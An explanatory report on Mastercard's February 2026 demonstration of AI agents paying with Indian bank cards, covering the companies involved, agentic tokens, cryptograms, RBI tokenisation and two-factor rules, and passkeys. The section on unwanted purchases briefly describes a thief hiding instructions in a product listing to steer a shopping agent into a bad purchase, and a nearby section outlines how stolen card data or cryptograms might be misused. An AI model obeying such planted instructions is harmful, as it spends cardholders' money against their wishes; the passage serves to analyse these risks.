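# Mastercard's 2026 demonstration of AI-agent card payments in India

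## The New Delhi demonstration and how card payments work

On 17 February 2026 Mastercard, the American company behind one of the world's largest card networks, showed an AI agent buying goods with Indian bank cards. The demonstration took place at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that the Indian government hosted at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps. Here the task was to find a product, choose it and pay for it. Payment companies use the term "agentic commerce" for shopping in which an agent does some or all of the searching, choosing and paying on a person's behalf. A month later, when announcing a similar purchase in South Korea, Mastercard (2026) defined the term more narrowly, as agents doing all three for cardholders.

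The purchases ran under Agent Pay, Mastercard's programme for card payments that AI agents start. Drawing on a Times of India report, AI News' *Mastercard's AI payment demo points to agent-led commerce* (2026) described the purchases as a controlled demonstration. Indian cardholders could not sign up at the summit. Mastercard's executives told reporters that a wider release would depend on regulatory approval and the readiness of the other companies involved.

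Mastercard hopes to reach a large market. Hindustan Times' *Mastercard's Nitendra Rajput* (2026), an interview with the head of the company's AI unit, cites central bank figures showing 552 million credit card payments in January 2026, worth ₹2.12 trillion, or about ₹3,800 each.

### The companies involved

A card payment passes through several companies. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and it approves or declines each payment. The acquirer is the bank that receives card payments for the merchant. A card network, in this case Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks, sets the rules they follow and works out what each owes the other. Most online shops in India also use a payment aggregator, a company that connects many merchants to the payment networks, so that a shop can accept cards and other methods through one contract.

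Hindustan Times named ten companies besides Mastercard:

| Company | Part in the payment | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Axis Bank | Issuer | One of India's largest private-sector banks |
| RBL Bank | Issuer | A smaller private-sector bank |
| Cashfree Payments | Aggregator | Online payments for businesses |
| Juspay | Aggregator | Payment software, much of it for large merchants |
| PayU | Aggregator | Online payments; part of the Dutch investment group Prosus |
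| Razorpay | Aggregator | Online payments and financial software for businesses |
| Swiggy | Merchant | Restaurant meals, delivered |
| Instamart | Merchant | Swiggy's rapid grocery delivery service |
| Vi | Merchant | Mobile phone network |
| Tira | Merchant | Beauty shop of the Reliance retail group |

Biometric Update's *Mastercard brings agentic commerce vision to India* gave the same names as the Hindustan Times in almost the same words, so the two lists probably come from one source and do little to confirm each other. Both put "including" before the merchants, so there may have been others. WhiteSight's newsletter *Agentic Finance* named Zepto and Zomato, which compete with Instamart and Swiggy. It gave no evidence for either name, so the Hindustan Times list is safer to rely on.

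None of these accounts names an acquirer, although a card payment cannot settle without one. Axis Bank is the acquirer for many Indian merchants, so it may also have filled that role here, but nobody reported that it did.

Several of the companies had already worked with Mastercard on pieces of the system. Mastercard (2024) chose India for the worldwide launch of its payment passkeys, which let shoppers approve online payments with a fingerprint, a face scan or a device PIN. Axis Bank, Juspay, Razorpay and PayU joined that pilot eighteen months before the summit. In July 2022, Mastercard had announced that it had enabled more than 200,000 online merchants in India to use tokens, which stand in for card numbers, for saved cards. At the summit, Gautam Aggarwal, Mastercard's president for India and South Asia, described agentic commerce as several things coming together and "not really one piece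 of technology", according to a Times of India report quoted by Biometric Update.

### What a visitor saw

Mastercard set up its display in the exhibition zone at Bharat Mandapam. The fullest description comes from Nitendra Rajput, who heads Mastercard's AI unit, AI Garage. In *Mastercard's 'Agentic Commerce' is ready for Indian requirements, says Nitendra Rajput* (Panda, 2026), he said that visitors first had to pick a language. The system worked in several Indian languages and accepted speech.

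The agent then searched for a product, assessed the seller's website and paid with stored card details. According to AI News, the user did not open an app or enter a card number. *Mastercard Advances Agentic AI Commerce in India* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the same outline. Rajput added that users must explicitly allow the system to use their tokens and passkeys.

The Mainstream's *Mastercard demonstrates agentic commerce transactions at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that the agents also recommended products, drawing on billions of past transactions. It is unclear how much this data improved the recommendations. A card network normally receives a record of where a person shopped, when, and how much they spent, but not what they bought. Such records could help an agent choose between shops, but would be much less useful for choosing between similar products.

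Aggarwal presented the demonstration as a solution to having too many apps. In the news agency ANI's same-day report, *Mastercard demonstrates readiness for a new era of AI-powered payments* (2026), Aggarwal's examples were ordering food, booking a restaurant table and paying bills. Each now requires opening a separate app and entering one's details again, a process Aggarwal wanted to replace with a single conversation. The choice of merchants fits that pitch fairly well, since people pay for meals, groceries and phone service often and without much thought.

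Rajput also stressed to Panda that Mastercard had built the system around India's data localisation rules, which require companies to keep payment data in the country. From 2021 until June 2022, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and payments regulator, barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian cardholders because it had not complied with those rules.

Panda's account relies on Rajput's description, and AI News relied on another newspaper, so it is unclear from these reports whether visitors who tried the agent at the stand triggered real card charges or watched a simulation. The transactions Mastercard announced may have been separate from the exhibit visitors tried.

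### An ordinary online card payment

The agent's role is easier to see by comparison with a normal purchase. For example, a customer in India might order ₹1,000 of cosmetics from an online shop and pay by credit card.

1. The customer fills a basket, goes to the checkout page and chooses to pay by card. The customer then types in the card number, expiry date and security code, or picks a saved card.
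2. The shop hands the order to its payment aggregator, along with the amount and an order number. Often the aggregator supplies the payment page itself, so that the card details never touch the shop's own computers.
3. The issuer checks that the person paying is the cardholder. Typically it texts a one-time code to the customer's phone, and the customer enters the code on the page. If the code is right, the issuer returns a coded value that serves as proof. This step is authentication.
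4. The aggregator sends a payment request to the acquirer, which passes it to the card network. The request contains the card number or token, the amount, the merchant's identity and the proof from step 3.
5. The network works out which bank issued the card and forwards the request there. If the request came with a token, the network first looks up the real card number behind it. It may also attach a score for the risk of fraud.
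6. The issuer makes its decision. It checks that the card is valid, that the customer has enough credit left and that nothing about the payment looks suspicious, and then it approves or declines. This step is authorisation. If the issuer approves, it sets aside ₹1,000 of the customer's credit limit.
7. The answer travels back through the network, the acquirer and the aggregator to the shop, normally within seconds, and the shop confirms the order.
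8. The money moves later, commonly over the next day or two. The issuer pays the acquirer by way of the network's settlement system, the acquirer pays the aggregator, and the aggregator pays the shop. The companies take their fees along the way. If those fees came to 2 per cent, the shop would receive ₹980, leaving tax aside. The customer repays the issuer when the monthly bill falls due.

Authentication establishes who is paying, while authorisation is the bank's decision on whether to let the payment through. A customer can enter the right code and still be refused because the card is over its limit. When Mastercard called the New Delhi purchase "fully authenticated", it was making a claim about identity that went beyond the usual check in step 3. According to AI News, the company said that its framework verifies both the user and the AI acting for the user. An ordinary card payment includes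 no check on an AI because the system assumes that a person is at the keyboard.

### What the agent takes over

The agent replaces the customer in steps 1 and 2. It searches, compares, fills the basket, completes the checkout page and starts the payment with a token it already has permission to use. The same banks and companies handle steps 4 to 8, and the issuer can still decline. "Whether agents or non-agents, our underlying technologies are quite the same," Aggarwal told ANI. The main addition is information about the agent. Mastercard's release on its New Zealand transactions described agents as "visible, governed participants" in the payment flow, meaning that the other parties can tell an agent is at work.

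Hindustan Times' *As AI agents go shopping, Cashfree wants to link intent and payments* (2026) reported in November, nearly nine months after the summit, that agents often struggle to select a payment option or fill in fields on checkout pages designed for people. Cashfree, one of the four aggregators in the demonstration, had by then built a separate checkout for agents. MPAI's *Merchants' Day Conference 2026* (2026), a report from an Indian alliance of merchants, summarised a talk by Ishan Sharma, head of sales at Juspay, another of the four aggregators. The talk was about the move from browsing and filling a cart to using agents that deal with sellers' agents. Sharma thought that India's payment systems and rules both had to catch up before they could fully support such purchases.

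The accounts of the demonstration are vaguest about step 3. AI News wrote that in agentic commerce the user may not be involved at the moment of purchase, so the system has to rely on consent the user gave earlier. The Mainstream reported that Agent Pay is built around explicit consent and does not remove the user's approval entirely. Both could be true if a person gives permission once, with conditions attached, and then leaves the agent to shop. AI News mentioned spending caps and limits on merchants as possible conditions, but not as features Mastercard had shown.

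The reports do not make clear whether the cardholder in New Delhi approved each purchase as it happened. If the cardholder approved every payment, for instance with a fingerprint, the agent was a shopping assistant attached to a fairly normal saved-card checkout. If not, Mastercard showed software spending a person's money on its own, which is a much bigger step and much harder to fit into Indian payment rules.

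### One purchase or several, live or simulated

The demonstration took place on 17 February 2026. ANI filed its report from the summit that evening, and Mastercard's Indian newsroom gives the same date. Any account that dates the demonstration to June 2026 is wrong.

The number of purchases is less clear. Mastercard's newsroom entry refers to "a fully authenticated agentic commerce transaction", in the singular. Hindustan Times and The Mainstream both wrote of transactions, and Biometric Update used the singular and the plural a few lines apart. A single online card payment normally has one issuer and one merchant, so cards from two banks imply at least two payments, and purchases from four merchants imply at least four. Either Mastercard completed several transactions and described them loosely in its newsroom entry, or it completed one at the summit and the longer list includes companies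 that had joined the programme without handling that payment. Several transactions seems more likely, because Hindustan Times stated directly that the first payments used cards from both banks. In a later release on Malaysia, Mastercard also counted India among the countries where it had completed "authenticated agentic transactions".

The purchases may not have been entirely real. The most specific account is Parameter's *Mastercard (MA) Stock Edges Higher Amid AI Agentic Payments Race*, an article on a stock-market site. It reports that Mastercard used real cards and real payment systems in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The dealings with merchants were reportedly simulated, because India did not yet have the connections that agents would need, so no order would have reached a shop.

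There is good reason to doubt that the Parameter article is about the New Delhi demonstration. It has no date, does not mention the summit, the two banks or any of the merchants, and refers to early 2026 as still to come. It reads like an account of an earlier Mastercard trial, probably in late 2025. If so, the February event may have been the first to use real merchants instead of simulated ones, which would explain why Mastercard announced a first after already showing something similar. This explanation is a guess, and Parameter is a weak source for either event.

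At the other extreme, The Paypers' *Mastercard rolls out authenticated agentic transactions across ASEAN* listed India among Mastercard's "live" deployments. Mastercard's own Malaysian release was slightly more careful, calling the Malaysian transaction live and the earlier ones in Australia, New Zealand and India authenticated. That distinction may be real or just a copywriter's habit, so it isn't reliable evidence. The better accounts support a middle position, in which the demonstration used real cards, a real network and named merchants under conditions that Mastercard controlled.

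The claim that these were the first such transactions in India also needs qualifying, because Razorpay presented agent payments over UPI, the country's instant bank-to-bank network, at the same summit.

### What Mastercard did not disclose

None of the reports identifies the AI model behind the agent or the company that ran it. Hindustan Times wrote that users will be able to choose their own agents, and The Mainstream listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and PayPal among Mastercard's partners, but neither detail establishes whose agent was used in New Delhi. Mastercard disclosed more in its announcement from South Korea, which said that an agent facilitated by CardInfoLink had booked a ride through a company called hoppa.

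The Indian reports do not give amounts either, or specify what the agent bought. A ₹200 grocery order and a ₹20,000 basket of cosmetics would follow the same eight steps, but an issuer and most cardholders would view them very differently. The reports also omit the total number of purchases, beyond what can be inferred from the list of participants.

The most serious omission is the failure rate. An AI agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, by choosing the wrong item or getting stuck on a payment page. A successful purchase at an exhibition proves that the agent, the aggregator, the network and the issuer can complete a payment together, but not how often they do. Estimating that would require the number of attempts, including those in rehearsal, which Mastercard did not publish.

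It is also unclear whose cards were used. They may have belonged to ordinary customers of Axis Bank and RBL Bank or to employees of the participating companies, or the banks may have issued them for the demonstration. No report mentions a cardholder from outside the demonstration or whether the goods arrived.

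## The card token issued to an AI agent

An agent that pays on someone's behalf needs something that stands for the card. Giving it the card number itself, along with the expiry date and security code, is risky. The number works at any online shop that takes the card, and it stays the same for years. A fraudster would have many chances to collect it, because an agent reads pages that strangers wrote and fills in forms at shops its user may never have visited. After a leak, the bank has to replace the card. In India, a company running an agent would also break central bank rules if it stored the number.

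Instead of the card number, Mastercard gives the agent a token, a substitute that works only under set conditions. Tokens are much older than shopping agents. *Mastercard x Checkout* (Dougall, 2025), an interview with Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, reported that the company had been working on them for a decade.

### How a card becomes a token

When a cardholder chooses to save a card in an app or at an online shop, the company that runs the app or shop, or a payment aggregator working for it, passes on the request. Whichever company does this is called the token requestor. A token service provider, which is either the card network or the issuer, creates the token and records which card it stands for. The issuer has to agree. It can refuse if it considers the risk too high, according to the Reserve Bank of India's FAQ *Device based Tokenisation* (2023).

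A token looks like a card number, so it works with existing bank and shop systems, but neither number can be calculated from the other. Solidgate, a payments company, contrasts tokens with encryption, which scrambles a card number so that someone with the right key can recover it. Converting a token back to a card number requires the token provider's records, and the RBI's rules allow only the provider that created the token to do this. According to Razorpay's *Tokenisation FAQs*, the cardholder never sees the token.

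A token also works in fewer places than a card. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Tokenisation* (2019), each token is unique to a combination of card, requestor and device, such as a phone. The Reserve Bank's *Tokenisation* (2021) replaced the device with the merchant for cards saved with online shops. Someone who saves the same Axis Bank card at Instamart and Tira therefore has two tokens. The provider must check that each payment request comes from the merchant and requestor the token belongs to. A marketplace counts as one merchant, however many sellers trade on it.

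The token's digits stay the same between payments, so a thief could copy them and try to reuse them. Each payment therefore also needs a cryptogram, a one-time code that shows someone is using the token properly. Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants*, a technical guide to the system that issues the company's ordinary tokens, describes how a shop gets this code. The shop stores a reference to the token and sends it to Mastercard when the customer pays. Mastercard returns the token, its expiry date and a new cryptogram. The network generates the code with a secret key, so it can recognise a genuine code and reject one it has already accepted.

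### How India moved saved cards to tokens

On 8 January 2019 the RBI allowed card networks to offer tokens to any app provider, at first only on mobile phones and tablets. In August 2021 it added laptops, desktops, watches and other connected devices. Its guidelines from March 2020 and March 2021 also barred payment aggregators and their merchants from storing customers' card details, so online shoppers might have to type in a full card number for every purchase.

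On 7 September 2021 the RBI offered a way round this by extending tokens to saved cards. It also ruled that from 1 January 2022 only issuers and card networks could store card numbers. Everyone else had to delete the numbers they held, but could keep the last four digits and the issuer's name to track payments.

The industry was not ready, and the RBI moved the deadline to 30 June 2022 and then to 30 September. It granted the second extension in *Restriction on Storage of Actual Card Data* (2022), which noted considerable progress in creating tokens but said that payments using them had not yet caught on with all types of merchant. Companies also had no alternative system for guest checkout, in which a shopper types in a card number without saving it.

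The Reserve Bank of India's July 2022 circular ruled out any further delay and told companies to delete stored card numbers before 1 October 2022. It allowed a merchant or its aggregator to keep the card number of a customer who checked out as a guest for up to four days after the purchase, or until settlement if that came sooner. Acquirers could keep such data until 31 January 2023 for other post-purchase processing. Mastercard's developer site now lists a product that turns a guest's card number into a token as available only in India.

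By the time of the New Delhi demonstration, Indian shops and aggregators had relied on tokens for saved cards for more than three years. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) requires a company to get the cardholder's explicit consent, backed by an additional authentication check, before it creates a token. Mastercard's system doesn't need this consent, and its guide describes how a shop can convert all its stored card numbers to tokens in bulk without involving customers. Under the RBI's *Tokenisation through Card Issuing Banks*, cardholders can also request tokens through their bank, by choosing from a list of merchants that the bank provides.

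The RBI wrote these rules for people who pay with their own device or have a card saved at a shop, so the rules are awkward to apply to an agent that buys from many shops. If the agent's operator requested saved-card tokens, it would need one for each combination of card and merchant. Using one card from each of the two banks in New Delhi at all four named merchants would require eight tokens. A device token could cover several shops, but the network has to confirm that each payment request comes from the registered device, and many agents run in data centres instead of on the user's phone. None of the accounts of the summit explains which arrangement Mastercard used or which company requested the tokens.

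### What Mastercard has said about agentic tokens

Mastercard announced agentic tokens on 29 April 2025, when it launched Agent Pay. Mastercard (2025) presented them as an extension of the tokens used for contactless phone payments and saved cards. The main difference is that Mastercard issues each agentic token for use by a particular agent, which must first register with the company. After a purchase in Singapore in March 2026, Mastercard (2026) wrote that each Agent Pay transaction uses a token "uniquely issued to each agent". It listed India among the countries with earlier agentic transactions, so the New Delhi purchases probably used such tokens too.

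If a cardholder lets two agents use the same card, separate tokens would let the bank tell the agents' purchases apart and block one agent without affecting the other or the card itself.

Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explained how an agent can use its token at a shop that has not prepared for agents. Most checkout pages have boxes for a card number, an expiry date and a security code. Mastercard puts the agentic token into a format called a Dynamic Token Verification Code, which fits those boxes, so the agent can fill in the same form as a human customer.

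A cardholder might want to limit an agent by merchant, amount and time, for example to one purchase of under ₹1,000 at Instamart before midnight. Mastercard advertises this kind of control, but only in general terms. In the launch release, it promised consumers "complete control over what the agent is allowed to purchase". Fourez mentioned "programmable transaction-level controls" and said the data merchants can receive includes transaction limits and validity windows (how long a permission lasts).

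Neither text makes clear who enforces these limits. If the network or issuer declines any payment that exceeds them, the cardholder has protection against a misbehaving agent. If the limits are only information for the shop, that protection depends on the shop checking them, though it has little reason to turn away a sale.

Indian cardholders already have some of these controls. A saved-card token works at only one merchant. Since 2019 the RBI has required companies to let customers set limits per transaction and per day on tokenised payments. Issuers and networks may also cap the number of payments in a day, week or month. But the RBI's 2019 and 2021 circulars do not provide for a permission that expires automatically after a few hours, which would suit a one-off task.

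Mastercard documents cancellation in detail for ordinary tokens. A shop must send a delete request when a customer removes a saved card. The issuer can also suspend, restore or delete a token, and Mastercard then notifies the shop. According to Mastercard's *MDES Customer Service*, the system can display the payments made with a token and, in India, switch off particular payment channels for it. The RBI requires issuers to show cardholders which merchants have tokens for their cards, and to let them cancel any of these tokens through an app, internet banking, a phone line or a branch. The network must be able to deactivate a token immediately when a customer reports a loss that could expose it.

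Replacing the card would not necessarily stop an agent from making payments. Mastercard normally links existing tokens to the new card number so saved cards keep working. In India, the issuer has to ask cardholders before linking a new card to the merchants that had the old one, which gives them a chance to drop permissions they have forgotten.

Much of this should carry over to agentic tokens if they run on the same system. Mastercard implies this on its Agent Pay product page, which describes registered agents as traceable "with Mastercard network tokens". Neither the launch release nor Fourez's article explains how a cardholder would cancel an agent's token. Those details are more likely to be on Agent Pay's own page on the developer site.

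The issuer should also receive more information than in an ordinary payment. According to Dougall's account of the interview with Fourez, an agentic token identifies the agent and is sent with details of the shopper's request. Fourez gave the example of a request for a specific pair of Adidas shoes, in the right size, for €80.

With those details, a bank could notice that an agent with permission to spend €80 was trying to spend €200. It would also have evidence if a customer falsely denied having asked for the shoes. But customers would lose privacy, because a bank does not normally know what they buy at a shop or their shoe size. A Mastercard executive has described this data sharing, and the company has made promises about it in a press release, but neither source lists the data fields an issuer gets. No report describes what Axis Bank or RBL Bank received in New Delhi.

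### An illustrative ₹640 order

This example follows an imaginary ₹640 grocery order from Instamart, paid for with an Axis Bank credit card. It is based on Mastercard's guide to ordinary tokens and the RBI's rules, and it assumes that the company running the agent requests the token itself. The New Delhi demonstration may have been set up differently.

The cardholder enrols the card once:

1. The cardholder adds a card ending in 4417 to the agent's app, agrees to its use at Instamart and sets a limit of ₹1,000 per purchase. Axis Bank checks the cardholder's identity, perhaps with a texted code.
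2. The agent company encrypts the card number and sends it to Mastercard with a request for a token. Mastercard checks that the card is eligible and obtains Axis Bank's approval.
3. Mastercard creates a token ending in 9023. It records that this token stands for card 4417 when the agent company uses it at Instamart. The company receives the token and a reference to it. It keeps the reference and the card's last four digits, and deletes the full card number.

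The payment comes later:

4. The agent fills a basket with ₹640 of groceries. The cardholder approves the payment in whatever way Indian rules require.
5. The agent company sends the reference to Mastercard, which returns token 9023, its expiry date and a new cryptogram.
6. Instamart's aggregator receives these details with the amount and passes them to the acquirer, which sends them on to Mastercard. Neither Instamart nor its aggregator receives the full card number.
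7. Mastercard checks that the token is active, that the request comes from Instamart and the agent company, and that the cryptogram is genuine and unused. It then looks up card 4417 and forwards the request to Axis Bank. If Agent Pay works as advertised, the request also identifies the agent and includes what the cardholder asked for.
8. Axis Bank checks the ₹1,000 limit and the available credit, looks for signs of fraud and approves the payment. The answer returns to Instamart, and nobody can use that cryptogram again.

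The next order would start at step 4, with the same token and a different cryptogram.

According to Mastercard's guide, the request in step 5 contains the token's reference, a request number and optionally a random number. It does not contain the amount, so the resulting cryptogram shows that the agent company asked to use the token but does not by itself tie the payment to ₹640. Any check on the amount has to happen elsewhere, for example in step 8.

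### What a thief could do

A thief who obtained the full number of card 4417, with its expiry date and security code, would still need to pass two-factor authentication at most Indian shops, perhaps by tricking the cardholder into revealing a texted code. Foreign shops are a better target because the Reserve Bank of India (2025) exempted cross-border payments from its general two-factor rule. However, by 1 October 2026 issuers must be able to authenticate one-off foreign online payments when the overseas merchant or acquirer requests it, and must have risk-based checks for all foreign online payments. The thief would therefore look for a foreign shop that doesn't request authentication, and hope the purchase passes Axis Bank's risk checks. The card number would remain usable until the bank blocked it.

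Token 9023 alone is much less useful to the thief. If the thief types it into another shop's checkout page, the payment should fail because the token belongs to Instamart. A new purchase at Instamart should also fail, because the thief has no cryptogram and cannot get one without access to the agent company's connection to Mastercard.

For recurring payments, Mastercard requires a cryptogram with the first payment, but the shop leaves it out of later ones. Protection then depends on the token's restriction to one merchant and on Mastercard's checks that acquirers are using the token as the programme allows. A thief outside Instamart would still have difficulty using the token, but a dishonest employee with access to Instamart's billing system might not.

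If the thief copies token 9023 and the cryptogram from the ₹640 order after the payment has gone through, the cryptogram won't help with another purchase. Mastercard has already accepted it once and should reject a second attempt, even at Instamart for the same amount. Solidgate describes the cryptogram as the reason a thief cannot replay a stolen token.

A stolen token is much more dangerous if the thief also gets an unused cryptogram. Mastercard's guide warns that storing the two together carries risks similar to storing a card number. Since March 2025, cryptograms may expire five days after Mastercard generates them, which limits the danger but still leaves plenty of time for an automated theft. The thief could try to pay for a different Instamart order, although Axis Bank's checks and the ₹1,000 limit would still apply.

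A similar risk arises when an agent types its code into an ordinary checkout form. A convincing fake shop could collect the code without completing the sale, then try to use it elsewhere. The thief's potential gain depends on how long the code lasts and whether it works at only one shop, but Fourez's article includes neither detail.

### Purchases the cardholder did not want

A thief who can manipulate the agent does not need to steal any of these details. For example, the thief might hide instructions in a product listing that lead the agent to buy an overpriced item. The agent company would then request a cryptogram for the right merchant as usual, and the token checks in step 7 would pass. They would also pass if the order were an honest mistake. The ₹1,000 limit would block a ₹6,400 order but not ₹640 of the wrong groceries.

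Checking the cardholder's identity carefully at enrolment seems to reduce fraud, but it does not solve this problem. *Tokenization and 3 D Secure* (2026), a paper from the payments consultancy Glenbrook Partners, cites data from Mastercard, which sells tokens, that put the effect on fraud reduction at 3.0x for tokens created with authentication and 1.8x for tokenisation alone. According to the paper, however, this check typically happens only once, when the provider creates the token, and does not validate the cardholder in later payments.

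The gap is less worrying at an ordinary shop, because a person normally chooses the goods and presses the button to pay. An agent might place an order months after enrolment, with nobody watching. India's two-factor rule requires a further check for most payments, but confirming that the cardholder is present does not show that the agent chose the right goods.

Mastercard is working on that problem separately from the token. In September 2025, Mastercard (2025) said it was helping to develop a standard for confirming that the shopper approved the amount, merchant and product. It was working with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless sign-in. Mastercard has since published a specification for signed records of a shopper's instructions. According to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*, the tools for using those records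 with Agent Pay were to follow.

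## How the cardholder's approval is proved under Indian rules

India's current two-factor rule is in the Reserve Bank of India's directions of 25 September 2025, which banks and payment companies had to follow by 1 April 2026. The directions define authentication as confirming the credentials of the customer "who is originating the payment instruction". At an ordinary checkout, that customer is the person who presses the button to pay. When an agent starts the payment, it is less clear when the customer gave the instruction, or whether they gave one for that purchase.

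### The two-factor rule

The RBI calls each credential a factor. A factor can be something the user has, such as a card or a software token, something the user knows, such as a PIN, or something the user is, such as a fingerprint. Unless the RBI has made an exemption, a domestic digital payment has to meet three conditions:

- The customer proves at least two distinct factors.
- The proof of at least one factor is unique to the transaction. A texted code passes because the bank generates a new one each time, while a fixed password fails. This condition does not apply when the customer pays with a physical card at a terminal.
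- The factors are independent, so a criminal who compromises one does not make the other less reliable.

Two factors were already the norm when Mastercard held its demonstration, six weeks before the compliance date. The RBI had not prescribed a particular factor, but most of the industry used a texted code as the second one. Customers were already using this code alongside their card details, so Rediff's *RBI's New Rules* (2026) overstates the change when it says the code is no longer sufficient on its own. RBI (2025), the press release that accompanied the directions, confirmed that companies could keep using texted codes.

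Texted codes are poorly suited to agent payments because an agent with access to the customer's messages could read the code and enter it itself. The bank would receive a correct code even if the customer didn't know about the purchase.

Banks can add checks when a payment looks risky, based on details such as the customer's location, device and past behaviour, but they can't drop below two factors just because a payment looks safe. Agents' purchases could trigger the extra checks because they may not resemble their users' habits. Rajput told Panda that Mastercard's own fraud system compares each payment with the past behaviour of that customer and similar customers. His example of a suspicious payment was a gambling transaction at 11 a.m. that did not fit the usual pattern.

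There is also no general exemption for small online purchases. A December 2016 circular relaxed the second-factor requirement for online card payments of up to ₹2,000 that used a card network's authentication service, but the 2025 directions repealed it. A rule like that would have suited Agent Pay, since Mastercard is a card network and many grocery and restaurant orders cost less than ₹2,000.

The directions list six exemptions, most of which are little use to an agent shopping online with a card:

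| Exempt payment | Could a shopping agent use it? |
|---|---|
| Small contactless card payments | No, because someone has to tap a card or device on a terminal |
| Recurring payments after the first, under an e-mandate | Yes, for repeat orders |
| Some prepaid products, including gift cards and public transport cards | Perhaps, with a gift card |
| Electronic road tolls | No |
| Small payments made offline | No, because the agent shops online |
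| Travel bookings on commercial or corporate cards | Perhaps, for business trips |

In August 2026, the copy of the directions on the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) website listed the same six exemptions, none of them for AI agents, but the RBI can add exemptions through separate circulars.

A gift card may be the simplest way to let an agent spend without approval. According to Rediff, it can hold up to ₹10,000, which limits the possible loss. In MPAI's *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026), the report on the merchants' conference in March, Juspay's Ishan Sharma suggests that agents might find more uses for closed-loop wallets, which hold money for spending with one company, than for payment networks that connect many companies.

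### How a payment passkey works

Mastercard's alternative to the texted code is the payment passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the customer's device. Axis Bank and three of the four aggregators in the New Delhi demonstration had joined India's passkey pilot in August 2024. Mastercard's announcement of the pilot did not name RBL Bank or the fourth aggregator, Cashfree, so it is less certain that RBL's cardholders could use passkeys by the time of the summit.

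The announcement describes only the shopper's steps, choosing a card and confirming the payment on a device. But it says the service combines standards from several bodies, including the FIDO Alliance and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for websites and browsers. Passkeys can follow these standards.

The customer creates it once:

1. The bank confirms that the customer is the cardholder, for example with a texted code.
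2. The customer's phone generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key in protected storage and sends the public key to the passkey service, which links it to the card. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

The phone then uses the passkey for each payment:

3. The service sends the phone a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before.
4. The phone asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or the device PIN, and checks the answer against what it has stored. The fingerprint or scan stays on the phone.
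5. If the answer matches, the phone signs the challenge with the private key. The resulting signature is a number that only someone with that key could have produced. The signed data also identifies the website and records that the phone checked the user.
6. The service verifies the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent. The issuer receives the result with the payment request and decides whether to approve the payment.

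A fake shop gains little by imitating this process. The phone will not use a passkey on the wrong website, and the customer has no code to give away. An old signature cannot be reused because each payment has a different challenge.

Passkeys also make checkout faster, according to Visa's P Rajagopal, who said at the March conference that guest shoppers take about two minutes to enter their card details, compared with 15 to 20 seconds to check out with a passkey. He said passkeys improve payment success by about 10 per cent. Visa promotes passkeys, and MPAI's summary does not explain how the company measured these results.

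### Whether one phone can supply two factors

A passkey combines something the user has (the private key) with something the user is (a fingerprint) or knows (a PIN). The RBI's definition explicitly includes software tokens and biometrics that a device checks itself, so a passkey should meet the requirement for two distinct factors.

A passkey payment should also satisfy the requirement for a unique proof, because the phone signs a new challenge each time. Rediff lists both a cryptographic key generated by the customer's device and a live biometric scan among the proofs that qualify. A fingerprint is the same at every purchase, so the signature makes each passkey payment's proof unique.

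The RBI requires the proof of approval to differ between transactions but does not require it to include the amount or the merchant's name, so a unique signature does not necessarily prove that the customer agreed to a particular price. European rules require a link to both the amount and the payee for most online payments. A W3C standard called Secure Payment Confirmation can provide that link by having the browser display both and include them in the signed data. Mastercard did not specify in its 2024 announcement whether its passkeys work this way. The link matters more when an agent has prepared the checkout, because the customer may never have seen the shop's own page.

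Independence is the hardest condition to judge. If a thief steals a locked phone, the card is still protected because the private key on the phone cannot be used without the owner's fingerprint or PIN. The card is also protected from someone who has only watched the owner type the PIN, because that person doesn't have the phone.

The protection is weaker if an attacker controls the phone's software, because the bank never sees the fingerprint and relies on the phone's report that it checked one. Malware that could both use the private key and forge this report would defeat both factors. Phones keep keys in protected hardware to make such an attack difficult. Some passkeys synchronise between devices through an online account, so an attacker who took over the account might be able to copy the key to another phone and unlock it there. Mastercard did not say in its announcement whether its passkeys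 can be copied from the original device.

The directions do not address whether one device may supply both factors, but there is a strong argument from UPI that it may. UPI customers commonly pay with a registered phone and a PIN typed into the same phone, and Rediff notes that the UPI PIN already qualifies as a valid factor. An RBI objection to using one device for both factors would therefore apply to much of UPI, India's most popular payment system.

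Payment companies treat passkeys as acceptable. Visa's Rajagopal said at the conference that passkeys comply with the 2025 directions and can replace texted codes. In 2024, Sanjeev Moghe, Axis Bank's head of cards and payments, described Mastercard's service as a way to authenticate payments without a texted code. Some banks may count the saved card as one factor and the passkey as the other, which would make the question about a single device less important. However, neither Visa nor Axis Bank is a neutral judge of the rules, and the RBI leaves much of the judgement to issuers. An issuer must ensure that its method is robust before using it and compensate customers in full for losses from payments that break the directions.

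The directions also require payment companies to make their authentication services available to all apps in the same operating environment, which includes the device and its operating system. This suggests Mastercard could not reserve passkeys for one agent's app. It is less clear how the requirement applies to an agent that runs in a data centre and has no app on the customer's phone.

### Approving a basket at checkout

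Suppose an agent fills a basket with ₹640 of groceries and asks the cardholder to approve the order. The cardholder reads the list and touches the fingerprint sensor, and the phone signs the challenge. This looks like an ordinary two-factor purchase, because the customer is present, the proof is unique to this payment, and the rules do not restrict who chooses the groceries.

The approval is only useful if the customer looks at what the agent has chosen. A prompt that shows only "₹640, Instamart" would not reveal that the agent had ordered the wrong rice. Someone who approves several orders a day may stop reading the prompts. Participants at the March conference argued that human checkpoints "must be meaningful, not performative", according to MPAI. The RBI's directions regulate proof of identity but don't set a standard for how much of the basket the customer has to see.

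### Buying later when a price falls

On Monday, a cardholder tells an agent to buy a ₹5,500 perfume if the price drops below ₹4,500. The price drops below that at 3 a.m. on Thursday. The agent has clear instructions and a working token, but the cardholder is asleep and can't unlock the passkey.

One possible solution is for the cardholder to sign the instruction on Monday. The signed record could name the perfume, the merchant and the maximum price, and expire after one use. Mastercard is developing signed records of this general kind. Supporters of this approach could argue that the customer proved two factors, and that the signature was unique because the agent could use it for only one transaction.

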